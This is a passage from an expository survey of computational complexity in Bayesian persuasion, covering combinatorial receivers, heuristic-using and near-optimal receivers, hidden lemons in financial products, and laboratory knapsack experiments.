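The other way to avoid this difficulty is to limit the number of states. A scheme can recommend a portfolio only if that portfolio is a best response at some belief, and few portfolios meet this condition when there are few states. Xu developed the idea for yes-or-no choices, and Fujii and Sakaue extended it to all matroids.

Suppose an investor picks two of three stocks. The economy will either grow, with probability 2/3, or slump.

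| Stock | Investor's payoff in growth | Investor's payoff in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 |

Her adviser earns a commission of 1 if she buys C. Let p be her probability of a slump. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. For each pair of stocks, find the beliefs at which they have the same expected payoff. A and B tie at p = 0.4, A and C at p = 5/9, and B and C at p = 0.75.
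2. Use these ties to cut the space of beliefs into cells. There are four: below 0.4, from 0.4 to 5/9, from 5/9 to 0.75, and above 0.75. Inside a cell, the ranking of the stocks never changes.
3. Take any belief inside each cell and run the greedy rule on the expected payoffs there. It picks A and B in the two lower cells and B and C in the two upper ones. No belief makes A with C the best pair.
4. Write the linear program again with only the sets found in step 3, both as recommendations and as alternatives.
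5. Solve it.

In the example, the adviser recommends B and C in every slump and in some share q of growth states. The only alternative left to rule out is A with B, so the persuasiveness condition is (1/3)(7 − 3) + (2/3)q(5 − 10) ≥ 0, which means q can be at most 0.4. At that maximum, he sells C with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(0.4) = 60%, compared with a third of the time under full disclosure and never if he gives no advice. The investor averages 7.67, the same as she would with no advice, while full disclosure would give her 9.

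The reduction is large for long lists. With 40 stocks and two states, there are 780 pairs and so at most 781 cells, which leaves the adviser at most 781 portfolios to consider instead of 848 million. The sender's own payoff can take any form, because the program only needs its value for each surviving set. However, the number of cells can grow like n raised to the power 2d, where d is one less than the number of states. With ten states and 40 stocks this is 40¹⁸, which is far more than the number of portfolios, so the bound no longer helps. The polynomial bound for a constant number of states is therefore useful when there are only two or three states.

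The algorithm also needs a condition on the receiver's payoffs, and an example from Xu shows why. There are two equally likely states and n yes-or-no choices, and each "yes" gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. Under the prior, the receiver is indifferent about all n choices, so a sender who reveals nothing can get any of the 2ⁿ combinations, although there are only two cells. Finding the combination that gives him the highest payoff can be intractable if his payoff is complicated. Fujii and Sakaue's non-degeneracy condition limits how many independent ties can occur at the same belief. The condition is mild, since small random changes to the payoffs would almost always keep too many ties from coinciding.

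The method fails for paths. The best set in a matroid depends only on how the elements rank, but the best route depends on totals. Suppose one route has roads of 3 km and 4 km, and another has roads of 1 km and 5 km. The second route is shorter, at 6 km rather than 7 km. If its longer road grows from 5 km to 8 km, the four roads rank as before, but the first route is now shorter. Cutting the belief space wherever two roads tie therefore doesn't determine which route is best in each cell. Cutting it wherever two *routes* tie doesn't work either, because even with two states, the number of routes that are shortest at some belief can grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the network. Listing all these routes can therefore take too long, but this doesn't prove that the sender's problem is hard with two states. Fujii and Sakaue say only that paths need a different approach.

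The same problem arises with a knapsack. In the three-item example, good news raises A's value from 9 to 14. A is the most valuable item both before and after the news, but the best bundle changes from B and C to A alone. The cells would correctly predict the choice of a knapsack receiver who used the greedy rule, because her choice depends only on a ranking.

### Whose problem is hard

These theorems assume that the receiver always finds her best response, so the difficulty lies entirely in the sender's design. In every case in the table, once the receiver has her posterior belief, she can easily solve her problem by sorting a list or running a shortest-path algorithm. Because the theorems involve combinatorial actions and NP-hardness, they are easy to misread as results about receivers who can't work out what to choose.

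With a knapsack receiver, the sender also has difficulty testing a scheme he has thought of. An adviser who faces the 40-stock investor can test one by working out her belief after each message and running the greedy rule. If she instead has a budget and the stocks have different prices, testing even a single recommendation requires showing that no affordable bundle is better.

The sender's difficulty does not necessarily protect the receiver. The theorems rule out only a fast method that does well in *every* case. An adviser with two states and three stocks, for example, can find his optimum by hand, and his client gains nothing from his advice.

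### Deciding once whether to follow

So far, the receiver has judged each recommendation as it arrives. Under a weaker requirement, she decides once, in advance, whether to follow the scheme at all. Xu has in mind software such as Google Maps, which people either adopt or abandon. Fujii and Sakaue describe an investor who can buy an investment trust, whose manager then picks the stocks, or build her own portfolio from what she already believes. A scheme is CCE-persuasive (after coarse correlated equilibrium, a concept from game theory) if following it is at least as good for her, on average, as the best action under her prior:

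Σθ ΣS μ(θ) · φ(θ, S) · r(θ, S) ≥ C, where C = maxS Σθ μ(θ) · r(θ, S).

This single inequality replaces the 7 × 10¹⁷ in the full program and lets the sender choose from more schemes. In the three-stock example, the inequality's bound C is 7.67. The adviser can now recommend stocks B and C in every slump, and in growth A and C two-thirds of the time and A and B otherwise. The investor still averages 7.67, but the adviser sells stock C with probability 78%, up from 60%. When the investor hears "A and C", she can infer that the economy is growing and that A and B would pay her 10, not 7, but she accepts this only because she has to take the scheme as a whole.

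The program also becomes easier to solve. The sender puts a weight y on the receiver's payoff and, in each state, picks the set with the highest s + y·r. A higher y gives her more, so he raises it until her average reaches C. In the example this happens at y = 1/3, where A with C and A with B score the same in growth and he can mix them. Fujii and Sakaue prove that if this weighted sum can be maximized quickly, the sender can quickly get as close as he likes to the best CCE-persuasive scheme. With linear payoffs, the greedy rule maximizes the sum for matroids and a shortest-path algorithm does so for paths, with no limit on the number of states. If the sender's payoff has diminishing returns in the set chosen, a known algorithm for matroids still gets him about 63% of the optimum. For yes-or-no choices, Xu proves that the sender can find the best scheme quickly exactly when he can quickly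 maximize his own payoff minus any linear function.

For a knapsack receiver, the benchmark C is the value of the best bundle under the prior, which is NP-hard to compute. Fast approximations for the knapsack don't fully meet the theorem's requirements, because the theorem allows an approximate answer for the sender's part of the weighted sum but not for the receiver's. A more practical problem is that the receiver doesn't know how well she could do on her own, so she will probably compare the scheme with the best bundle she has found. In the 10 kg example, the greedy rule finds a bundle worth 9, when the best is worth 13, so a scheme that averaged 9 would look acceptable to her.

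### When evaluating an action is hard

Chen comes closer to modelling a receiver with a hard choice, although it does so through her attitude to risk. Chen's receiver judges an action by its average payoff in the worst outcomes, for example the worst 20% of the probability. If an action normally pays 10 but fails and pays 0 with probability p, it is worth 10 − 50p to her while p is below 0.2, and 0 for higher p. Its worth is therefore the larger of two linear functions of her belief, 10 − 50p and 0. In general, an action's worth is the largest of several linear functions, at most one for each state.

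Merging two messages can fail with this receiver, but it is safe if the same piece was the largest at both beliefs. The sender can therefore label each message with both an action and a piece, and the usual linear program works again. With m states and L pieces in all, the program has mL variables and at most m + L² constraints.

This requires a list of the pieces. In Chen's hardness proof, the pieces are hard to list because they correspond to cliques in a graph, which are sets of dots that are all joined to one another. Suppose the dots are people, joined if they know one another. The state is which one of n people a project will need, and all are equally likely. The receiver can play safe, which is worth 1, or take on the project. The project is worth the highest probability that her belief gives to any group of K people who all know one another, or 0 if there is no such group. The sender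 gets 1 if she takes it on. Chen proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether the sender can get her to take on the project with probability at least K/n, because he can do so only if such a group exists.

The same payoffs fit an ordinary receiver who maximizes her expected payoff and whose action is to choose a combination. Suppose taking on the project means hiring a team of K people who all know one another, and her payoff is 1 if the team includes the person needed. The project's worth is then her expected payoff from the best team. Finding that team at an arbitrary belief is NP-hard, unlike finding the best set in a matroid or the shortest path.

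With 40 people and teams of ten, the project is worth 10/40 = 0.25 under the prior if a suitable team exists and 0 if none does. To find out which, the receiver has to determine whether any of the 848 million possible teams is suitable. She doesn't need to know here, because both values are below the safe payoff of 1. If the safe payoff were only 0.2, her choice would depend on whether a suitable team exists.

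Telling the receiver exactly who is needed doesn't help her. She would then have to decide whether that person belongs to *some* suitable team, and anyone who could always answer that quickly could also tell whether a suitable team exists, by asking about each person in turn. Suppose instead that the sender says only that the person is one of ten, and names ten people who all know one another. The receiver knows less about who is needed, but she can check the 45 pairs and confirm that hiring the ten pays 1 for certain. If any pair were strangers, no suitable team could contain all ten, so the project would be worth less than 1 and she would decline. In Camara's product menus, by contrast, full disclosure makes the choice easy.

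Chen assumes a receiver who always knows what the project is worth. The sender's design problem is then easy. Naming the person every time would be an optimal scheme, because the receiver would accept whenever that person belonged to a suitable team. The theorem is formally about how much the sender can achieve, but all of its difficulty comes from valuing the receiver's action. If the receiver can't do that valuation, the named group gives her a certificate as well as information. The standard model doesn't account for the certificate, because it assumes that messages matter only through beliefs.

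This is still a worst-case construction, and real projects rarely depend on cliques. But any action that opens up a further choice, such as entering a shop or signing with a contractor, is worth as much as the best plan that can follow it, and the receiver may have no list of those plans.

### Facts that are hard to find and easy to adopt

In Wojtowicz's model, the sender also searches through combinations, but of true facts, and the receiver has no combination to choose. Wojtowicz proves that finding a selection of facts that raises the receiver's belief above the threshold is NP-hard, though checking whether a given selection does so is quick.

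Wojtowicz argues from exact cover, the problem of picking sets that together include every element exactly once. The printed argument has a gap, because it assumes that no two sets overlap whenever no element is common to *all* of them. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} contain no exact cover, but the three corresponding facts together make the claim certain, so exact cover and the sender's problem don't always have the same answer.

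The theorem is still true, and there is a short proof using the related problem of set cover. Suppose each fact answers some objections to the claim but also rules out one of the equally likely ways the claim could be true. Suppose also that any unanswered objection is enough to push the receiver's belief in the claim below the threshold, and that one small doubt remains whatever the sender reports. The sender then has to answer every objection with few enough facts to keep the belief above the threshold. Finding such a small collection of facts is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

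Wojtowicz uses the result to explain why litigation, public relations and similar work have needed so much skilled labour, and why people accept a ready-made case when they could have assembled their own from public information. If that is right, the difficulty of searching has given receivers some protection. Some cases are easy, though. If the facts are independent measurements and the claim is that the true average is high, the sender just reports the highest ones.

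Fast machine search weakens this protection more in some cases than in others. Twenty facts allow about a million selections. At a minute each, a person would need two years without sleep to try them all, and a computer would finish almost at once. Sixty facts allow about 10¹⁸ selections, and each further thousandfold increase in search speed adds only about ten facts to the list a computer can search in the same time. These figures assume that every selection is tried, but good software seldom needs to do that, and the sender needs only a selection that clears the threshold, not the best one. So the protection probably disappears for short lists and for cases with a simple structure, and remains where there are many facts and each changes what the others mean. The theorem doesn't establish how much everyday persuasion is of either kind.

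The receiver may also be able to search. If the facts are public, she can look for a selection of them that lowers her belief, and easier search helps her as much as it helps the sender. If only the sender has the facts, easier search helps only him, and her remaining defence is to ask how he chose what to report. Wojtowicz's receiver never does this because she takes the reported facts at face value. The receiver in the standard game knows the signalling scheme and would account for the sender's selection.

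## Theory of what a sender gains from a receiver's heuristics

In the last section, the sender designed his messages for a receiver who always finds her best response. If she uses a shortcut and he knows which one, he can design them for the shortcut instead. Hardly any published theory covers a receiver who also has to choose a combination. The following example is invented for illustration.

### A greedy receiver

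A receiver is filling a bag that holds 10 kg. Items B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth 7. The sender's item, S, weighs 6 kg. It is worth 12 with probability 1/3 and 3 otherwise, and only the sender knows which. He earns 1 whenever she takes S.

The receiver can take either S alone or both B and C, because nothing fits alongside S. B and C are worth 14 together and S is worth at most 12, so an optimising receiver never takes S, whatever the sender tells her.

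A greedy receiver who ranks items by expected value per kilo makes a different comparison. B and C each offer 1.4 per kilo, so she takes S first once its expected value reaches 6 × 1.4 = 8.4, if she breaks ties in the sender's favor as before. Without information S is worth 6 to her, and she takes B and C. The sender therefore recommends S whenever it is good and in a share q of the cases where it is bad. Its expected value after a recommendation is

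(1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × q × 3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × q),

which equals 8.4 when q = 1/3. She now takes S with probability 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, and her average payoff is (5/9)(8.4) + (4/9)(14), or about 10.9. With no information she would have had 14, and with full disclosure 13.3.

True information, correctly interpreted, has lowered this receiver's payoff by more than a fifth. That can't happen to a receiver who maximizes her expected payoff, because she could always ignore the message and do as well as before. The apple buyer, for example, gained almost nothing from the seller's scheme but didn't lose by it.

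The damage depends on the exact rule:

| Receiver's rule | How often she takes S | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best bundle | Never | 14 |
| Greedy by value per kilo | 56% | 10.9 |
| Greedy by value | 75% | 8.75 |
| Greedy by value per kilo, then compare with the first item that didn't fit | 56% | 10.9 |
| Start from each item in turn, fill up greedily, keep the best result | Never | 14 |

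Ranking by value is worse for the receiver because S then only has to look as good as a single 5 kg item. The fourth rule, the repaired one that guarantees half the best value, doesn't help here because she compares S with B alone. The last rule works because once she has started from B, S no longer fits, so she adds C.

A sender with a different item could exploit that rule too. Suppose the limit is 12 kg, three items weigh 4 kg and are worth 5 each, and S weighs 5 kg. Once S is worth 6.25, the receiver ends up with S and one other item whichever item she starts from. Her total is then 11.25, while the other three items would give her 15. She would find the better choice by starting from every pair of items, but each increase in the number of starting items multiplies her work by roughly the number of items available.

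Sometimes the sender does best by saying nothing. Suppose S is always worth 7.2, and either B or C, with equal probability, is worth 10 and the other nothing. Together B and C are always worth 10, so a receiver who takes both doesn't need to know which is which. If a greedy receiver knows which one is valuable, she takes it first, has no room left for S, and adds the other. If she doesn't know, B and C each have an expected value of 1 per kilo, compared with 1.2 for S, so she takes S.

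This also breaks the revelation principle. "B is the good one" and "C is the good one" each lead her to take both, but merging the two messages leads her to take S. The fix is similar to the one in the last section for a receiver who judges actions by their worst outcomes. The sender labels each message with a complete ranking of the items by value per kilo, not just with a bundle. Averaging beliefs that give the same ranking preserves that ranking, so a linear program works again, and few rankings are possible when there are few states. With two or three states, the sender can therefore quickly compute his best scheme against a greedy knapsack receiver, although he would struggle even to test a scheme against a receiver who optimises.

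### Receivers who nearly optimise

Published results mostly describe the receiver by how much she loses, without saying what rule she follows. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and let her take any action within δ of the best. They assume that each state has a single best action, better than any other by at least Δ, and that every action is the best one in some state. Let p be the probability of the rarest state. Then the sender's optimum is within

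δ / (pΔ)

of what he would get from a perfect optimiser, whether her errors hurt him as much as possible or help him as much as possible. If she also strays outside the margin with probability ε, the bound grows by ε.

The proof changes the sender's scheme so that, with a small probability α, he instead recommends whatever is best for the receiver in the actual state. Following any recommendation is then better for her than any alternative by at least αpΔ, so an α just above δ/(pΔ) makes even a careless receiver obey and lowers the sender's expected payoff by at most α. The same change turns any scheme that exploits her errors into one that a perfect optimiser would follow, again lowering his payoff by at most α. Since the changed scheme can't beat the standard optimum, her errors can raise his payoff above that optimum by at most α.

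In the prosecutor example, if the court's payoff is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and δ is 0.01, the bound puts the conviction rate within 3.3 percentage points of 60%. Direct calculation gives a narrower range, from 59.4% to 60.6%.

Chen and Lin show by example that some assumption about the actions is necessary. Two states are equally likely. The receiver gets 1 if she takes the second action in the second state, and the sender gets 1 if the receiver takes the first action in the first state. Payoffs are otherwise zero. If the sender fully discloses the state and the receiver breaks ties in his favor, he averages 1/2. But the second action is never worse for her than the first, so she can always take it, and then he gets nothing under any scheme.

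*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024), a later paper that subsumes these results, requires only that for every action there is some *belief* at which it beats all others by at least G. The receiver may now act at random, provided her average loss is at most δ. If the sender's payoffs lie between −B and B, her errors can raise his payoff by at most 2B(1 + 2/p)δ/G when δ is small, but they can lower it by much more, in proportion to √δ.

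The apple sale, also one of Lin and Chen's examples, illustrates the difference. A buyer who gives up at most 0.01 on average can raise sales from 66.7% to at most 67.7%, but she can also cut them to about 51%, even if the seller plans for this. His usual scheme leaves her almost indifferent, so she loses almost nothing by refusing an apple and can refuse many within the 0.01 limit. To keep her buying, he has to recommend fewer bad apples.

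When margins are wide, the sender can lose much of his payoff by recommending single actions. He lost half of it in Yang and Zhang's earlier example with two actions and three states, where the margins were too wide for Chen and Lin's bound to apply. Yang and Zhang label each message with the receiver's best action and the full set of actions she might take instead. With n actions there are up to n·2ⁿ⁻¹ such messages, or 5,120 for ten actions, and a linear program finds the best scheme. When there are few states, most labels don't match any belief. The sender can find the ones that do by starting from one of them and changing a single action at a time.

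With many states and many actions, finding the sender's exact optimum is NP-hard. Yang and Zhang prove this using the problem of deciding whether, in a list of numbers that sum to zero, exactly half of them also sum to zero. Each number becomes a state. Other actions tempt the receiver, and the sender does worse unless each message leaves the receiver equally unsure among half the states, with numbers that sum to zero. The receiver's choice is easy because she has only about twice as many actions as there are states, so the difficulty lies in the sender's computation. Yang and Zhang also give an approximate method that runs in quasi-polynomial time, between polynomial and exponential. With ten states, ten actions and an error of 0.1, its bound on the number of messages has more than 3,700 digits.

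### Random errors and predictable ones

Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study a receiver with two actions who chooses by quantal response. She takes the better action more often than the worse one, and she errs less often as the difference in their payoffs grows. If buying an apple has expected payoff x, she buys with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). At β = 0 she buys with probability 1/2, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the better action.

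When the sender cares only about the receiver's action and not about the state, the less rational the receiver is, the more information his best scheme gives her. The apple buyer with β = 5 buys more than 99% of the time when she knows the apple is good, but only half the time when she is indifferent. The scheme designed for a perfectly rational buyer, which recommends half the bad apples, sells to her 33.6% of the time, no more than full disclosure does. Recommending about 24% of the bad apples raises that to 42.4%.

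The buyer does better too, averaging about 0.14 per apple, while a perfect buyer averages almost nothing under the scheme designed for perfect buyers. Because the buyer is unreliable, the seller has to leave her a real reason to buy. The greedy receiver, by contrast, makes the same mistake every time, and it favors S. Senders profit from predictable errors but may lose money from random ones.

Feng and colleagues also ask what a sender can do if he doesn't know β. If he cares only about the receiver's action, the best scheme for a perfectly rational receiver always gets him at least half of what he could get if he knew β. If his payoff also depends on the state, as when a platform earns more from some videos than from others, no scheme guarantees him any fixed fraction of that amount, even with only two states.

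Learning from experience can also make a receiver predictable. Lin and Chen consider one who takes whichever action has the highest total payoff so far after the message she has just seen. In their example, two states are equally likely. A risky action earns her 1 in the second state and loses her 1 in the first, and a safe action always earns her 0. A third action, which earns her almost nothing in the first state and gives her a loss in the second, matters little. The sender gains 2 if she plays safe in the second state and loses 2 if she plays safe in the first. Against a receiver who always makes her best choice, he can average no more than 0.

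Against the learner, the sender announces the state truthfully for half the rounds, using one message for each state, and then swaps the messages. The risky action has a terrible record after the message that now stands for the second state, so she plays safe and he gets 2. After the other message, the risky action's record is still good, so she keeps taking it and loses 1. He averages about 1/2 a round and she averages about 0, although every message identified the state. (This calculation works only if one entry in the printed payoff table is 0, not −2.) A receiver with a stricter learning rule, who also checks whether she should have replaced each action she took with another, avoids this mistake, and the sender's extra gain disappears over time.

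### When the action is a combination

The bounds on nearly optimal receivers don't carry over well to bundles. In a knapsack problem, if items B and C fit together and always have some value, taking B alone is always worse than taking both, which violates the assumption that no action is dominated. Chen and Lin's stronger assumption also requires at least as many states as actions. With 40 items that all fit, there must be at least about a trillion states, so the rarest has a probability of at most one in a trillion. Their bound is then useful only if δ is less than a trillionth of Δ.

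A bound on the sender's gain can be too loose to be useful even when his true gain is small. Suppose he sells ten independent apples and wants to sell as many as possible. The rarest state, in which all ten are good, has probability 1/59,049. Lin and Chen's formula then allows him a gain of about 2.4 million times δ, and it applies only when δ is below 0.00001. But the apples don't compete for space, and each extra bad apple the receiver buys lowers her payoff by 1, so his true gain can't exceed δ.

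When items do compete, a small error by the receiver can greatly increase the sender's sales. In the 10 kg example, if B and C are worth only 6.05 each, or 12.1 together, an optimiser still never takes S. But fast near-exact methods for the knapsack round values, and a receiver who rounds down to whole numbers sees a tie at 12 when S is good. If she breaks the tie in the sender's favor, he sells S a third of the time, and she loses about 0.3% on average. Near-ties like this are easy to find because there are so many bundles, and a seller who can adjust his product can create one.

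The result for quantal response is less sensitive to the number of actions. According to Lin and Chen, such a receiver loses on average at most (1 + log(|A|β))/β, where |A| is the number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Since this bound depends on |A| only through its logarithm, going from two actions to the trillion bundles of 40 items raises the β that guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 only from about 840 to about 3,700. But to pick each bundle with exactly the right probability, the receiver must in effect evaluate all of them, which she is assumed to be unable to do.

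Yang and Zhang's method becomes impractical even sooner. Five items that all fit make 32 bundles, so the receiver has 32 actions, which allow up to 69 billion labels.

### The receiver's loss and the sender's gain

An approximation guarantee partly protects the receiver from persuasion. Suppose her method always obtains at least a fraction c of the best payoff at her current belief. An optimiser who hears the sender's messages does at least as well on average as one who hears nothing, so the receiver averages at least c times the best payoff she could get without information. In the 10 kg example, the repaired greedy rule guarantees her 7, and she gets 10.9. A method that always comes within 1% of the best payoff guarantees her 13.86, and she would never take S.

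The plain greedy rule has no such floor. In the earlier example with a 100 kg item worth 100, suppose the 1 kg item belongs to the sender and is worth 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The sender can recommend it whenever it is worth 2 and two-thirds of the time when it is worth nothing. The receiver then takes it 80% of the time, and her average payoff falls from 100 to about 21.

The guarantee does not limit the sender's gain, as the near-tie showed. Someone who measured only the receiver's losses could conclude that the sender had no influence, even though he had changed her decision a third of the time.

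Receivers with other combinatorial problems may be guaranteed a much smaller share of the best value. Suppose an employer wants to pick a team of k people from n applicants so that as many pairs as possible have worked together before. This is the densest k-subgraph problem. *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010) gives a fast method that guarantees a share of the best team's pairs, and this share shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 applicants, it is about a tenth, ignoring constants. An adviser could recommend a team with twice as many of these pairs as the one the employer found, and it might still have only a fifth as many as the best team. But he may have no better method than she does. His advantage is greatest when he designed the problem himself and knows where the good or bad parts are.

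### Other levers

A sender can also exploit a shortcut by means other than messages. Each invented example below starts from the 10 kg bag, with B and C worth 7 each.

| Lever | Shortcut it relies on | Case | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message content | Ranking items by expected value per kilo | Recommend S when it is good and a third of the time when it is bad | 14 → 10.9 |
| Order | Taking the first items that meet a standard | Show S first to someone who accepts anything with an expected value of at least 1 per kilo | 14 → 6 |
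| Added option | Ranking by value per kilo | Add a 1 kg trinket worth 1.5. She takes it and B, can't fit C, and fills up with a 4 kg item worth 2 | 14 → 10.5 |
| Size | Ranking by value per kilo | Shrink S to 4.2 kg. She takes S and then B | 14 → 13 |

When a receiver relies on heuristics, a sender can influence her choice through order, added options and size without giving her any new information about what the items are worth. Drawing her attention to an option she hadn't considered can work in the same way.

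Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, look for the best options to add when each member of a group picks a single item. One aim is promotion, which means making a target the favorite among the *original* items for as many people as possible. An added option can change how a person ranks the original items under elimination by aspects, but not under the multinomial logit model, which has the same form as quantal response, because there it reduces the choice probability of every original item by the same proportion.

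Suppose a diner gives weight 4 to fish, 5 to steak and 1 to ribeye, and chooses a dish by picking an aspect with probability proportional to its weight. Offered fish or a ribeye steak, she chooses fish 40% of the time. If the menu adds a filet steak, with weight 1 for filet, she chooses each steak about 32% of the time and fish 36%. Fish is now ahead of the ribeye, but its own share has fallen. In a model like this one, where each item has a random value to her and she takes the highest, an added option can never make anyone more likely to pick the target. A restaurant that earns money on each fish therefore gains nothing from the filet, while a sponsor who only needs fish to beat ribeye does gain. For a greedy receiver who is building a bundle, an added option can make the target more likely to be picked, as the trinket example shows.

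Tomlinson and Benson prove that finding which added options best promote an item is NP-hard in general under elimination by aspects and two other models with context effects. Choosing options that make a group agree is NP-hard even in the logit model with two people, two original items and identical tastes for the new items. Under suitable restrictions, promotion becomes easy, but producing agreement or disagreement stays hard. Their approximate methods did well on data about transport, insurance and online shopping. The sender again faces the hard computation, since each person's choice follows a simple model.

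A seller can also set prices to exploit a buyer's shortcut, but finding the best prices can be hard even when he knows the shortcut. Briest, Gualà and colleagues (2012), in *On stackelberg pricing with computationally bounded customers*, consider buyers who can't optimise and use a publicly known algorithm. In one version, the buyer needs items with a certain total weight at the lowest cost, and her greedy rule never pays more than twice the minimum. Finding the seller's best prices is NP-hard, but a fast method gets him within a factor of slightly more than two of the highest revenue. In another version, she has to cover a list of needs with sets of items. The seller can find the best prices quickly if each need appears in two sets, but not always if it appears in three, unless P = NP.

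*On a Stackelberg Subset Sum Game* studies a similar form of influence, in which one party changes the weights of its own items and the other chooses items by a known greedy rule. A bigger change increases what each chosen item earns but makes the rule less likely to choose it.

### Products that hide bad assets

A seller can also build products so that buyers can't tell the bad ones from the good. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) study a bank that turns loans into many collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that each pay out of a pool of loans. Some classes of loans are lemons that always default, and only the bank knows which. All other loans default half the time. The contents of every pool are public.

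In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. Suppose a bank has ten products with 100 loans each, and a product fails if more than 65 of its loans default. Thirty of the loans are lemons. If the bank puts three lemons in each pool, the expected number of failures is about 0.02. If it puts all 30 in one pool, that product fails about 45% of the time and the others hardly ever do, so the expected number of failures rises to about 0.46 even though the loans are the same.

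Arora and colleagues call the loaded products a booby trap. A buyer with unlimited computing power would find it by checking every possible set of lemon classes to see whether any turned up too often in some group of products. Such a pattern almost never arises by chance, so the bank couldn't blame bad luck. A real buyer has to find a dense cluster hidden in a large random network of products and loan classes. This is related to the team problem. Arora and colleagues assume that, for suitable sizes, no fast method can distinguish a network with a planted cluster from one without. The assumption is more specialized than P ≠ NP because it concerns typical random networks and not just the worst case.

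The lemon cost measures the damage as the drop in the products' expected payoff when the number of lemon classes goes from zero to its maximum and the bank places them to its own advantage. Suppose 1,000 products of 100 loans each draw on 3,000 classes, of which n are lemons on average. Selling the loans directly has a lemon cost of about n. Leaving out constants, the all-or-nothing products reduce it to about 0.3n if buyers can rule out a trap, but raise it to about 1.7n if they can't. For the more common kind of CDO, whose payout falls gradually as defaults mount, the figures are about 0.03n and 0.17n. These CDOs still protect buyers from the bank's private knowledge when buyers can't rule out a trap, but less than they would if buyers could.

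The bank profits from a trap only if buyers assume that the pools are random. A buyer who knows that she can't check may assume the worst and pay less. Honest banks then lose money because they have no simple way to prove that a trap is absent, just as showing one bundle doesn't prove that no other bundle is better. The buyer decides only whether to buy at the asking price, so the result is about the difficulty of forming the right belief about the product, not of choosing a combination.

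According to *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010), sellers appear to have packed lemons into CDOs without buyers' knowledge before the 2008 crisis. The magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* recalls that the US securities regulator alleged Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against a product called Abacus help pick its mortgages. Two banks that bought it lost almost $1 billion within months. But the case doesn't show that hard computation fooled anyone, because those buyers didn't know how the loans were selected, and somebody could have told them. Arora and colleagues expect their theory to be difficult to test on past trades, because there is no public record of them and, in some versions of the model, buyers can't prove tampering even after losing their money.

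## Laboratory experiments with people facing hard choices

A sender can exploit only the shortcuts that people take. To see which shortcuts people take when choosing bundles of items, Murawski and Bossaerts gave participants knapsack problems and recorded every item they added or removed. The experiment had no sender, and participants faced no uncertainty because they could see all the weights and values. The results therefore concern the receiver's choice, not her beliefs.

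### Filling a knapsack by hand

Twenty people aged 18 to 30 tried eight knapsack problems, or instances, twice each, with four minutes per attempt. Each item appeared on screen as a square showing its value and weight. Participants clicked items into and out of the knapsack, while the software displayed running totals and showed a warning if an item wouldn't fit. They pressed the space bar when they thought they had found the best bundle. Each attempt paid up to $4, depending on how close the bundle's value came to the maximum.

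Participants found the best bundle in 37.4% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 3% on the hardest instance to 74% on the easiest, and individual participants' rates ranged from 6% to 56%. Few people ran out of time, and the average attempt took 172 seconds.

By value they did much better, averaging 97.4% of the maximum. Adding items at random until nothing else fit would have given them 85.3%, so they closed about four-fifths of the gap between that and a perfect score. They tried about 14 bundles per attempt, while the average instance had 1,381 full bundles, meaning ones with no room for another item. A random search would have found the best bundle only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just trying bundles at random.

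The pay scheme gave participants little reason to look for the exact optimum. If pay was proportional to value, the average shortfall cost a participant about ten cents. But higher pay might not have helped. People who spent longer or made more moves got slightly better values but were no more likely to find the best bundle. Most of them also kept searching well after their bundles had stopped improving.

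### The Sahni-k measure of difficulty

The greedy rule picks items in order of value per unit of weight, and some instances are hard because this rule misses the best bundle. The Sahni-k measure is the number of items a person must choose correctly before the greedy rule can complete the best bundle. If the greedy rule finds the best bundle from the start, k is 0.

In the three-item example with a 10 kg limit, the greedy rule takes A and misses the best bundle, B with C. If the receiver puts B in first, A no longer fits and the greedy rule adds C. So k, the minimum number of items she must put in herself for the greedy rule to find the best bundle, is 1. With ten items and a k of 4, she might have to try 210 starting sets of four. A sender who built the problem or solved it by computer can work out k, but the receiver can't do so in advance because she would need to know the best bundle.

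Participants succeeded less often as k rose. Murawski and Bossaerts report the same pattern in an earlier experiment that gave these instances to 124 people. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports it again for 40 people, who succeeded in about half of their attempts. But participants also succeeded less often when there were more items, and when heavier items were worth more, which makes it harder to rank items by value per unit of weight. Eight instances are too few to separate these causes.

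Difficulty for a computer can be quite different from difficulty for people. A computer can solve an instance exactly by filling in a table, but the size of that table did not predict how well people did. One instance had ten items and a weight limit of 1,900, which made its table too large for anyone to keep in mind.

### Greedy starts and sticky items

In their first few moves, participants favored the items with the most value per unit of weight. Once the knapsack was full, they looked for swaps. People who swapped several items at a time did better on instances with a high k, where single swaps are unlikely to lead from the greedy bundle to the best one.

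Participants' first full bundle influenced their final one. The more items they would have had to change to turn the first bundle into the best one, the further their final bundle tended to be from the best one. Murawski and Bossaerts think people forget why they chose an early item and leave it in because they assume they had a reason. The wrong items that participants did remove were usually ones they had added recently.

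This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Near the start of an attempt every item is recent, so even random removals would include many recent ones. The link between first and final bundles might partly reflect differences in difficulty, because on hard instances a greedy start is far from the best bundle and people also search less successfully. The analysis adjusts for differences between participants but not between instances.

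Participants shared a greedy start but went on to explore different bundles. On average, each person looked at only 3.6% of the possible bundles in an instance, but the twenty participants together looked at 42.1%. A sender who knew about the greedy rule could predict a receiver's first moves fairly well, but her final bundle much less well.

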